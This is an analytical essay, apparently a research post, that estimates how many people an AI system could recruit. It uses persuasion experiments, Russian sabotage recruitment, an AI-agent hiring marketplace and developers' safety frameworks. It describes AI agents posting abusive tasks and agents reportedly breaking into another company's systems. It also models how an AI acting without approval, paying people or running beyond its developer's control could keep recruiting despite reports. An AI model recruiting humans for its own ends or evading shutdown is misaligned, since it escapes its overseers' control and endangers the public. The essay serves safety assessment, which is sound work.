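The comparison with a stranger fits less well when people already use the AI every day. In the romance-scam experiment, an AI got nearly half of the participants to install an app after a week of friendly chat, although they believed they were talking to a human. Nobody has measured whether long-term users would treat a chatbot's request more like one from a friend or one from a stranger.

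### Sabotage for hire

Since early 2024, Russian intelligence services have systematically recruited Ukrainians, largely through messaging apps, to carry out arson, bombings and killings in their own country. Ukrainian officials have published several counts of the resulting attacks and arrests. The figures on attacks come from Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026), and the early figures on arrests come from Perepechko's *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation*. Later figures on minors come from InternetUA's *Від «легкого заробітку» до вбивства військових. Як ФСБ вербує підлітків* and *Росія вербує українських підлітків для диверсій* (both 2026).

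| What officials counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Recruits detained between spring 2024 and about mid-2025 | Over 700, including about 175 minors |
| Minors recruited from 2024 to 2026 | 365, or 26.4% of all recruits |
| Minors charged since Russia's full-scale invasion | 45, of whom courts have convicted 23 |
| Children who, with their parents, reported an attempt to recruit them | 285 |
| Terrorist attacks in 2024 | 9 |
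| Terrorist attacks in 2025 | 61, including 27 that police stopped during preparation |
| Terrorist attacks in 2026, up to August | 31, plus 14 that the authorities prevented |

If 365 minors are 26.4% of all recruits, there were about 1,380 recruits in total. Assuming about 30 million people live in the territory Ukraine controls, that is about 46 recruits per million residents over nearly three years. An effect of that size would be far too small to detect in a persuasion experiment, yet these recruits caused serious harm.

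The pace of recruitment seems fairly steady, at about 45 people a month. Officials counted about 700 recruits detained in roughly the first 15 months and about 680 people recruited in the next 16, so the comparison is rough. Prosecutors counted 45 minors charged, only an eighth of the number the security service counted as recruited, and the published figures don't explain the gap.

These counts can't be turned into a success rate, because nobody has published how many people the recruiters approached. The 1,380 recruits would be a rate of 1.4% if the recruiters approached 100,000 people, and 0.014% if they approached 10 million. The number of recruits is also uncertain, since it leaves out anyone the authorities never identified and possibly people who agreed but did nothing.

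Most people who ignore a message never tell the police, so the 285 children who reported an approach don't reveal what share of those approached agreed. Counting only them and the 365 recruited minors would give 56%, which is far too high. If one in 20 of those who didn't agree reported the approach, the rate would be about 6%. If one in 1,000 did, it would be about 0.13%. The reports do show that recruiting widely exposes a campaign, and police say the reports helped to prevent attacks.

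Figures from the rest of Europe are even less complete. wPolityce.pl's *Sabotaż na zlecenie Rosji. ABW ujawnia, jak działał 18-letni Ukrainiec* (2026) reports that Polish prosecutors charged an 18-year-old with carrying out sabotage tasks for Russian services. Ukrinform's *У Польщі затримали п’ятьох українців за підозрою у диверсії* reports that five people aged 17 to 21 were arrested in Poland on similar suspicions. Teraz.sk's *Ukrajina a Poľsko odhalili sieť ruských agentov* (4 December 2026) reports that Ukraine and Poland had uncovered a network that was also active in the Baltic states. These cases show that the recruitment crosses borders, but not how common it is.

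According to RFE/RL's *ФСБ отчиталась о подростках, завербованных в "Дайвинчике"*, Russia's security service, the FSB, also said that in one year it had arrested 56 people aged 12 to 24 who had been recruited through a dating service. Both governments are at war and have reasons to publicise such arrests, so their counts deserve more caution than a church's membership records.

Figures on espionage through professional networks count approaches but not recruits. In October 2023, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain on sites such as LinkedIn. Dividing the number of Ukrainian recruits by the number of British approaches would not give a meaningful recruitment rate, because the recruiters in the two campaigns wanted different things from different people.

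### AI agents as employers

RentAHuman, the marketplace where AI agents can hire people, provides counts for several stages. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the 303 tasks they examined offered 12,049 places, because many tasks were open to more than one worker. People viewed the tasks 568,948 times and submitted 29,953 applications, or about one for every 19 views. (Elsewhere the paper gives 50,953 applications, but the lower figure matches its breakdown by type of access.)

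Requesters had filled only 295 places, about 2% of those on offer, though the paper's breakdown puts the share at 0.8%. Completed hires were therefore rare even though many workers were willing. The records may miss some work, however, because 35 of the 37 tasks marked as complete showed no worker hired. One of the researchers also did a trivial task, following an Instagram page, and submitted proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

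Many of the tasks were ordinary, such as software development, but some looked abusive. Two people independently classified every task, and the suspicious ones fall into six groups, including creating fraudulent accounts, impersonating someone in job interviews and gathering information about places or people. The six groups contain 35 tasks, but the paper elsewhere gives a total of 51 abusive ones, so the share was between 12% and 17% of all tasks. The definition of abuse was broad enough to include automated requests to telephone a public library and confirm its opening hours.

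Some suspicious tasks attracted more applications than usual. A typical task attracted 29, while one connected to the interview impersonation attracted 72, one seeking help with login codes attracted 79 and one seeking new email accounts attracted 87. These are individual examples, and another request for email accounts attracted only eight. Applying also doesn't commit anyone to doing the work. Still, there is no sign in these figures that a dubious purpose reliably deters people when they are offered money.

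Some postings seem to have come from AI agents, though people may have written them. One offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body", and received 31 applications. Another asked someone to bring a cold drink to the agent's user at a venue in Barcelona at an exact time. The paper doesn't report whether anybody delivered the drink.

Agents have also brought people together without paying them. In June 2025, agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, organised a story-reading event in a San Francisco park. About two dozen people came; the goal was 100. Humans helped with the arrangements, and the novelty of an event organised by AI was presumably part of the attraction. There is no count of the people who saw the invitation, so the attendance doesn't give a recruitment rate either.

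In a much more serious case, a chatbot encouraged a man's plan instead of making a request. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a mentally ill man who told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot replied with approval, and police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he committed the crime. The plan was his own, so he was not a recruit, but the case is evidence that a chatbot can contribute to an extreme act.

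### When a wage replaces persuasion

Krook points out that an AI agent with access to money has an advantage over one that can only persuade. A worker doesn't have to believe in the employer's cause, or even know what it is. In the threshold model, a wage brings more people past the threshold for acting, no matter who offers it. Paid recruits are therefore evidence of what people will do for money rather than of how persuasive the recruiter is.

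Most of the Ukrainian recruits seem to fit this description. InternetUA cites an analysis by a Ukrainian nonprofit and state bodies, which found that about 80% of recruited minors acted for money. 112.ua cites security service statistics from 2025 in which 55% of those caught were unemployed. Perepechko reports that recruiters promised payments of $100 to $1,000.

Payment is cheaper than persuasion when

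wage < cost per conversation / persuasion rate

Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 per conversation. At that price, a petition signature costs about $29, so paying people to sign would save little. For a request that only one person in 10,000 accepts, persuasion costs $36,800 per recruit. Any wage below that would be cheaper if the operator could easily find people who would accept it. A marketplace makes finding them easier because workers come to the employer.

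The fewer people who will help for free, the more an operator gains by paying. An assessment that tests only persuasion could therefore seriously underestimate how many people an AI with a budget could recruit, particularly for tasks that seem harmless. Payment won't work for every task, though, because some people would refuse at any price, and those with access to critical systems may already be well paid.

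Once an operator pays, the lowest of three limits determines the number of recruits. The first is money. A budget of $100,000 would buy 4,000 tasks at RentAHuman's median price of $25. Paying one worker for a $25 task every week for two years would cost $2,600, whereas a committed believer might work for free. An AI acting without its operator's approval would also have to obtain the money.

False promises of payment can weaken this limit. InternetUA describes a girl who was allegedly promised $1,000 for an arson attack and never received it. A recruiter who doesn't pay can spend less on each recruit, but will probably find it harder to get the same person to act again.

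The second limit is how many people will accept the work, which depends on what they know about its purpose. Krook argues that a worker's criminal liability probably also depends on this knowledge. The Ukrainian security service told the Financial Times that most recruits acted knowingly, but that some had been deceived. Two teenagers, for example, thought they were playing a game with a cash prize. Workers on RentAHuman couldn't tell whether an AI was employing them, because the site labelled nearly every requester as human, including those behind all 99 tasks that arrived through software.

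Recruiters also hide their purpose outside paid work. Sexton reports that 18% of American members of the Unification Church didn't realise which church they were joining until after they had joined. Hiding the purpose may bring in many more people when the task itself looks harmless, but a recruiter can't make a task such as arson look harmless by describing it differently.

Platform rules are the third limit. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on the tasks they had collected. The rules flagged 52 tasks, and the researchers considered only one of those legitimate. The site appeared to have no such screening at the time. But they developed the rules on the same tasks and warn that a more careful requester could avoid them, so screening would probably work less well in future.

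### Comparing the cases

| Case | Cost of the act to the recruit | Existing tie | Payment | Knew whom they served | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unification Church workshops | High | Usually weak | None | Mostly | About 10% of guests joined |
| Missionaries at the door | High | None | None | Yes | 0.1% of contacts converted |
| Missionaries in a friend's home | High | Strong | None | Yes | About 50% of contacts converted |
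| Sabotage in Ukraine | Very high | Usually none | $100 to $1,000 promised | Most acted knowingly | About 1,380 recruits, approaches unknown |
| RentAHuman | Mostly low | None | Median $25 | Couldn't tell if it was an AI | 29,953 applications, 295 places filled |
| AI Village event | Low | Mostly none | None | Yes | About two dozen people, invitations unknown |

The two missionary rates are the fairest comparison in the table because both involve the same church and commitment. They differ by a factor of 500, which is larger than any difference in persuasive skill that researchers have measured between AI models or between AI and people. How recruiters meet people, and how interested those people already are, can therefore matter far more than how well the recruiters argue.

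The effect of payment is harder to isolate. None of these cases compares the same request with and without a wage, and the people who look for work on a marketplace differ from those who answer the door to a missionary. A trial could offer randomly chosen people different amounts, including nothing, for the same harmless but tedious task. It would show how much recruitment rises with pay, and whether an AI gets more people to accept a given wage than a plain written advertisement does.

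None of the cases involves an AI openly asking strangers to take a serious risk for no pay. Door-to-door missionaries come closest, and their rate of 0.1% is a more realistic starting point than the 12.8% from the petition experiments. Even 0.1% is probably too high, since most people who joined the church expected their lives to improve.

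## How is a campaign estimate put together, and what is it good for?

Every stage of the funnel now has at least one measured rate for an easy request, so multiplying the rates gives an estimate for a whole campaign. Suppose an AI texts a million strangers and asks those who talk to it to sign a petition. If 1.7% of them reply, 15% of those who reply stay in conversation, and the conversation raises signing by 12.8 percentage points, then

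1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.15 × 0.128 = about 326 extra signers

The messages lead to 17,000 replies, 2,550 conversations and about 326 signers. The naive calculation, which assumed a million conversations, gave 128,000 signers, or 392 times as many.

The first two rates come from Tadepalli's summary of a CBS News report and describe a single midterm campaign. The 15% is the middle of the summary's range of 10 to 20%, which matches the range Vector Political gave. The reply rate is less certain, since it was about half as high in Wisconsin, perhaps partly because the text announced that it came from a virtual assistant. According to NPR, California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose this in the first message. CBS News also reports that campaigns use these agents to record what voters care about and only sometimes to change their minds, so many of the conversations behind these rates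 may have contained no request.

### Which step matters most?

The next table changes one step at a time and keeps the other two at their central values.

| Step | Low, central and high value | Extra signers per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reply | 0.9%, 1.7%, 5% | 173 to 960 |
| Share of those who stay | 10%, 15%, 20% | 218 to 435 |
| Effect on signing, in percentage points | 1.8, 12.8, 23.7 | 46 to 604 |

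The reply rate ranges from the Wisconsin figure to the bottom of Vector Political's claimed range. The highest estimate of the effect comes from the best instructions in the petition experiments. The lowest estimate applies the experts' 14% multiplier for video advertisements, which is probably too low for people who have chosen to talk.

Multiplying all the low values gives 16 signers, and multiplying all the high values gives 2,370. Both are unlikely, because every step would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a fairer way to combine the ranges is to take the logarithm of each range's ratio of high to low, square the logarithms, add them and take the square root. The result is the logarithm of the combined range's ratio, which here is about 24 and gives a range of about 40 to 960 signers.

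The estimate is small mainly because few people engage, but its largest source of uncertainty is the effect of the conversation. Knowing that effect exactly would cut the uncertainty from a factor of 24 to a factor of about 6, while knowing the reply rate exactly would cut it only to about 15. A researcher with money for one more study should therefore measure how well the AI persuades people who answered an unsolicited message.

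The errors may not be independent, though. If openings that attract more replies also attract people who are less likely to act, the true range is narrower than the one this method gives.

### People who act without replying

The calculation also assumes that a message affects only people who hold a conversation, which can be badly wrong for easy requests. In *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Sweeney and Visnaw tested whether one text message would prompt inactive voters to update their registration. In Ohio, 5% of people sent the text did so, compared with 4% of those who weren't. In Rhode Island, the shares were at least 10% and 9%.

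One percentage point is 10,000 people per million messages, about 30 times the 326 signers in the funnel estimate. The two requests differ, and voters may have had their own reasons to update a registration. But most people who act on a text like this don't need to reply to it, so a funnel that counts only conversations would miss them. For an easy request, comparing everyone who receives a message with a similar group that doesn't works better than multiplying the funnel's stages.

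This omission matters less for demanding requests. Few people would take a serious risk for a stranger on the strength of one text.

### When the request is costly

The 12.8-point effect doesn't apply to a demanding request, and nobody has measured the effect for one. The threshold model can show how much the estimate depends on that missing number. The table applies its two curves to the 2,550 conversations, assuming that the people who talk are typical of the population. It counts everyone above the threshold after the conversation, since hardly anybody would do something extreme without being asked.

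| Height of the bar, in standard deviations | Expected recruits, normal curve | Expected recruits, heavy-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 5 |

The choice of curve changes the answer by a factor of 30 with the bar at 4, which is more than the total uncertainty in the petition estimate, and by a factor of about 1,200 with the bar at 5. Better data on reply rates would then hardly improve the estimate.

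Real recruitment could also exceed both curves. At the door-to-door missionaries' rate of 0.1%, a million contacts would produce 1,000 converts, 100 times the heavy-tailed figure with the bar at 4. A visitor at the door is harder to ignore than a text, and the converts thought they would benefit from joining, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat the heavy-tailed column as a maximum.

### An expected number is not a probability

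Suppose an assessor concludes that a campaign would produce 0.5 recruits on average. If one recruit is enough to cause harm, the assessor needs to know the chance of getting at least one. When a very large number of people each have a tiny, independent chance of agreeing, the number of recruits follows a Poisson distribution, and

chance of at least one recruit = 1 − e^(−mean) = 1 − e^(−0.5) = 39%

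This holds only if the assessor knows the rate. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the request is one some people would accept, in which case the campaign would produce 5 recruits on average, and a 90% chance that nobody would accept it. The mean is still 0.5, but the chance of at least one recruit is now

0.1 × (1 − e^(−5)) = about 10%

| | Known rate, mean of 0.5 | Unknown rate, mean of 5 or 0 |
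|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one recruit | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of at least ten recruits | About 1 in 6 billion | 0.3% |
| Chance of at least one recruit in ten such campaigns | 99% | 10% |

Uncertainty about the recruitment rate makes a campaign less likely to recruit at least one person but much more likely to recruit a large group. It also makes repeating the campaign less reliable. Ten campaigns would almost certainly recruit somebody if the rate were known, but when it is unknown they could all fail, because they all face the same population and it may contain nobody who would agree.

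The same problem arises when an assessor averages over the two curves. If the bar is 5 and each curve has a 50% chance of being right, the mean is about 2.6 recruits. Putting that mean into the Poisson formula gives a 92% chance of at least one recruit, but the correct answer is about 50%, because recruits are almost certain under one curve and almost impossible under the other. An estimate should therefore state the chance of reaching the number of recruits that matters, which the assessor calculates under each assumption and then averages.

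### Recruits before the first report

The estimate so far assumes that the campaign reaches everyone on its list, but someone may report it before then. In a simple model, each contact has a probability *r* of producing a recruit and a probability *q* of producing a report, and one report ends the campaign.

Most contacts produce neither. Leaving those aside, each remaining contact is a recruit with probability *r*/(*r* + *q*), which is therefore the chance that the campaign gains anyone before it ends. To gain two recruits, the same thing has to happen twice in a row, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected number:

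chance of at least one recruit = r / (r + q)

expected recruits = r / q

If one contact in 10,000 produces a recruit and one in 1,000 produces a report, the campaign lasts about 1,000 contacts on average. It produces an average of 0.1 recruits and has a 9% chance of producing any.

Neither formula includes the number of people on the list. Once a campaign is large enough that a report is nearly certain, adding another million names gains nothing. This is a strong reason not to multiply a small rate by a huge population. With the bar at 4, for example, the heavy-tailed curve gave 10 recruits per million messages. If one message in 10,000 led to a report and the first report ended the campaign, the expected number of recruits would fall from 10 to 0.1.

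The model assumes that the campaign stops as soon as someone reports it. But an AI can hold many conversations in parallel, and every contact it makes between the first report and the shutdown has the usual chance of producing a recruit. If it made 100,000 contacts in that time, with *r* still at one in 10,000, it would gain another 10 recruits. How quickly somebody acts on a report can therefore matter more than how many people make one. Recruits who later change their minds and confess would reduce the total.

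### Campaigns that survive reports

Many reports don't stop the campaign. The recipient may tell a company that doesn't investigate, or the company may close one account while the rest of the campaign continues. The table uses the same values of *r* and *q* and changes only what it takes to stop the campaign.

| What ends the campaign | Expected recruits | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The first report | 0.1 | 9% |
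| The tenth report | 1 | 61% |
| The hundredth report | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Any report, with a 1% chance each time | 10 | 91% |

The campaigns in the last two rows have the same expected number of recruits but different chances of recruiting nobody, because when any report can end a campaign, an early one may end it before it recruits anyone.

Russia's campaign to recruit Ukrainians has continued despite hundreds of reports. It also gives a rough value for *r*/*q*, the ratio of recruits to reports, which can be calculated without knowing how many people the recruiters approached. Officials counted 365 recruited minors and 285 children who reported an approach, a ratio of about 1.3. If the first report had ended the campaign, the recruiters could have expected to recruit one or two minors instead of 365. The ratio is uncertain, partly because the two counts may not cover exactly the same period.

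An AI that depends on a company's servers is easier to stop than a Russian intelligence service, because the company can cut the AI off everywhere at once, while the Ukrainian police have no way to shut down the service. An AI that runs on computers its developer doesn't control would be closer to the Russian case.

Influence operations are the best-documented of the disrupted AI campaigns. OpenAI's first report covered five, including the Chinese operation Spamouflage, which had kept going for years even though social media companies repeatedly removed its accounts. Like the other four, it spread very little. So a campaign can survive detection and still get little attention.

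These cases can't provide a value for *q*. OpenAI found the operations by investigating the use of its own models, so finding them did not depend on how many recipients complained. Undetected operations are missing from the record. OpenAI also rated how far the content spread, not how many people acted on it.

### One insider, a few helpers or a crowd

Whether an estimate is reassuring depends on how many people a plan needs.

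| What the plan needs | What to estimate | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One well-placed insider | The chance that at least one of a few particular people agrees | How those people already use AI, and records of insider cases |
| A few people to run errands | The chance of getting that many before the campaign ends | Trials that vary payment, and records from marketplaces and sabotage cases |
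| A mass following | The average effect on a large population, and how long it lasts | Field experiments, polls and election results |

When the AI needs to recruit an insider, the size of the wider population does not matter. In the earlier example, five employees have access to a critical system. If each has a 1% chance of entering a conversation with the AI and a 1% chance of agreeing if they do, the chance of recruiting at least one is about 0.05%. If the AI is already their assistant at work, all five are in conversation with it, and the chance rises about a hundredfold, to 4.9%, even though the AI is no more persuasive.

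To have a 90% chance of recruiting at least three people, a campaign must be large enough to recruit 5.3 on average. With the bar at 4, that takes about half a million messages under the heavy-tailed curve and 15 million under the normal one. At one report per 10,000 messages, the campaign would have to keep running despite about 50 reports in the first case and 1,500 in the second. For ordinary errands, an operator with money would probably do better to offer a wage.

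Unsolicited texts are a poor way to build a mass following. At 326 signers per million messages, collecting 100,000 signatures would take more than 300 million messages, each to a different person. An AI with hundreds of millions of regular users doesn't face this limit, but in the eight-week experiment such persuasion changed voting intentions by only about one percentage point.

All of these calculations assume that people decide independently. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, counts changing what people think others will do as a form of persuasion, such as convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. Suppose that ten generals each have a 5% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the expected number who join is 0.5, and the chance that all ten join is about one in ten trillion. If each joins only when the others do, the expected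 number is still 0.5, but the chance that all ten join is 5%. A funnel can therefore get the average right but greatly understate the chance that all ten join.

Linch's definition leaves out simple payment, which an estimate of how many people would act for an AI has to include.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

AI developers publish frameworks that list the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

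Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends the same protection against theft as for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It argues against more expensive protection, saying that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. This is a reasonable argument about mass manipulation, which takes time and gives many people a chance to report it. It is weaker for a plan that needs only one insider, who might do the damage before anybody noticed.

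The threshold does not specify a number of people. It refers to expected harm, so applying it properly would require estimating how many people would act and what they would do. But the words "systematically and substantially" suggest a large effect on the typical person, and a model that recruited ten people in a million might not meet that standard.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google's human experiments are the foundation for testing its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and that success in one domain did not predict success in another. That finding is a good reason to test specific situations, as Google does, and to distrust any estimate that applies an effect measured with petitions to a different request. King adds that laboratory behaviour may not predict real-world behaviour. Google is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations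 and plans to study audio, video and AI agents.

### OpenAI's changes of course

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its main risks. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. That threshold at least concerned action, but a model could recruit thousands of people from a large population while falling far short of convincing almost anyone.

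OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from its list of risks. To stay on the list, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe risk was one that could kill or badly injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It also said that many of the problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

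Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI appeared to be changing its approach and might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that including persuasion had been one of the first version's strengths, and that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a "research category", OpenAI's label for risks that need more study.

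Removing persuasion from OpenAI's tracked categories is much easier to justify than leaving it out of the research categories as well. Persuasion alone rarely kills anyone, and a recruit who helps to make a weapon or attack a power grid contributes to a harm that OpenAI tracks under another category. The framework also mentions "successful social engineering attacks" (tricking people into giving access or information) as part of long-range autonomy, which is a research category. But somebody still has to estimate how easily a model could find such helpers. If the problem was that nobody could measure persuasion risk well enough, that was a reason to make it a research category, since OpenAI uses those to develop better threat models and measurements.

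OpenAI returned to persuasion in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the earlier framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It also sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A few recruits could plausibly cause harm on that scale.

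OpenAI has defined capability tiers for the other three risks and estimates the probability and severity of their harm. It says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation, and it has set no tiers for it because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. In the recruit-or-report model, testing before release measures *r*, while monitoring raises *q*, the chance that a contact exposes the campaign. Raising *q* helps even if *r* is unknown. But monitoring works only while the model runs on systems the company can observe, and it can come too late if one recruit is enough.

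The framework may change again. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document after agents it was testing broke into another company's systems and a forthcoming model appeared to approach a critical level of hacking ability. The measures Axios describes concern monitoring, security and alignment, not persuasion.

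In their frameworks, Google and OpenAI both define manipulation risk mainly as something people do with a model. Google places it under misuse, and OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. Both companies treat loss of control separately, with levels based on abilities such as stealth, deception and autonomous work. An AI that recruits people for its own purposes involves both kinds of risk, and neither framework has a level for it.

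### Tests in Britain and China

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, took part in most of the largest persuasion experiments. Gausen explained that the institute tests on people because automated tests are limited. The petition experiments come closest to counting recruits because they measure the share of people who act. But the published results cover only the effect of a conversation. The researchers do not multiply that effect by an engagement rate or estimate how many people a campaign would enlist.

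*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) sorted models into three zones. Models in the green zone can be released routinely, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards, and those in the red zone should have their development or release suspended. Most of the 18 models tested were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and none was in the red zone for any risk. The lab counted persuasion as successful if the opinion of a person or another AI model shifted significantly. Its results are therefore even harder to convert into a number of recruits than those of a petition experiment.

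### From test results to recruits

None of these organisations has published a conversion from its test results to a number of recruits. A single figure would be misleading because the answer depends so much on the tail. A developer could still publish a range for one clearly defined request, along with the engagement rate, tail and chance of a report that it assumed. Outsiders could then see which assumption a decision to release the model depended on, and debate it.

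Such an estimate would also show when testing persuasion alone is the wrong priority. In the petition example, a new model that was 50% more persuasive would raise the number of signers from 326 to about 490. If the old model instead talked with all million people, for instance because it was built into an app they already use, the number could rise to as many as 128,000. For recruitment, the scope of a release could therefore matter far more than the difference in persuasiveness between models. Google already lists scope of release among the factors its assessors can consider once a model reaches a threshold.
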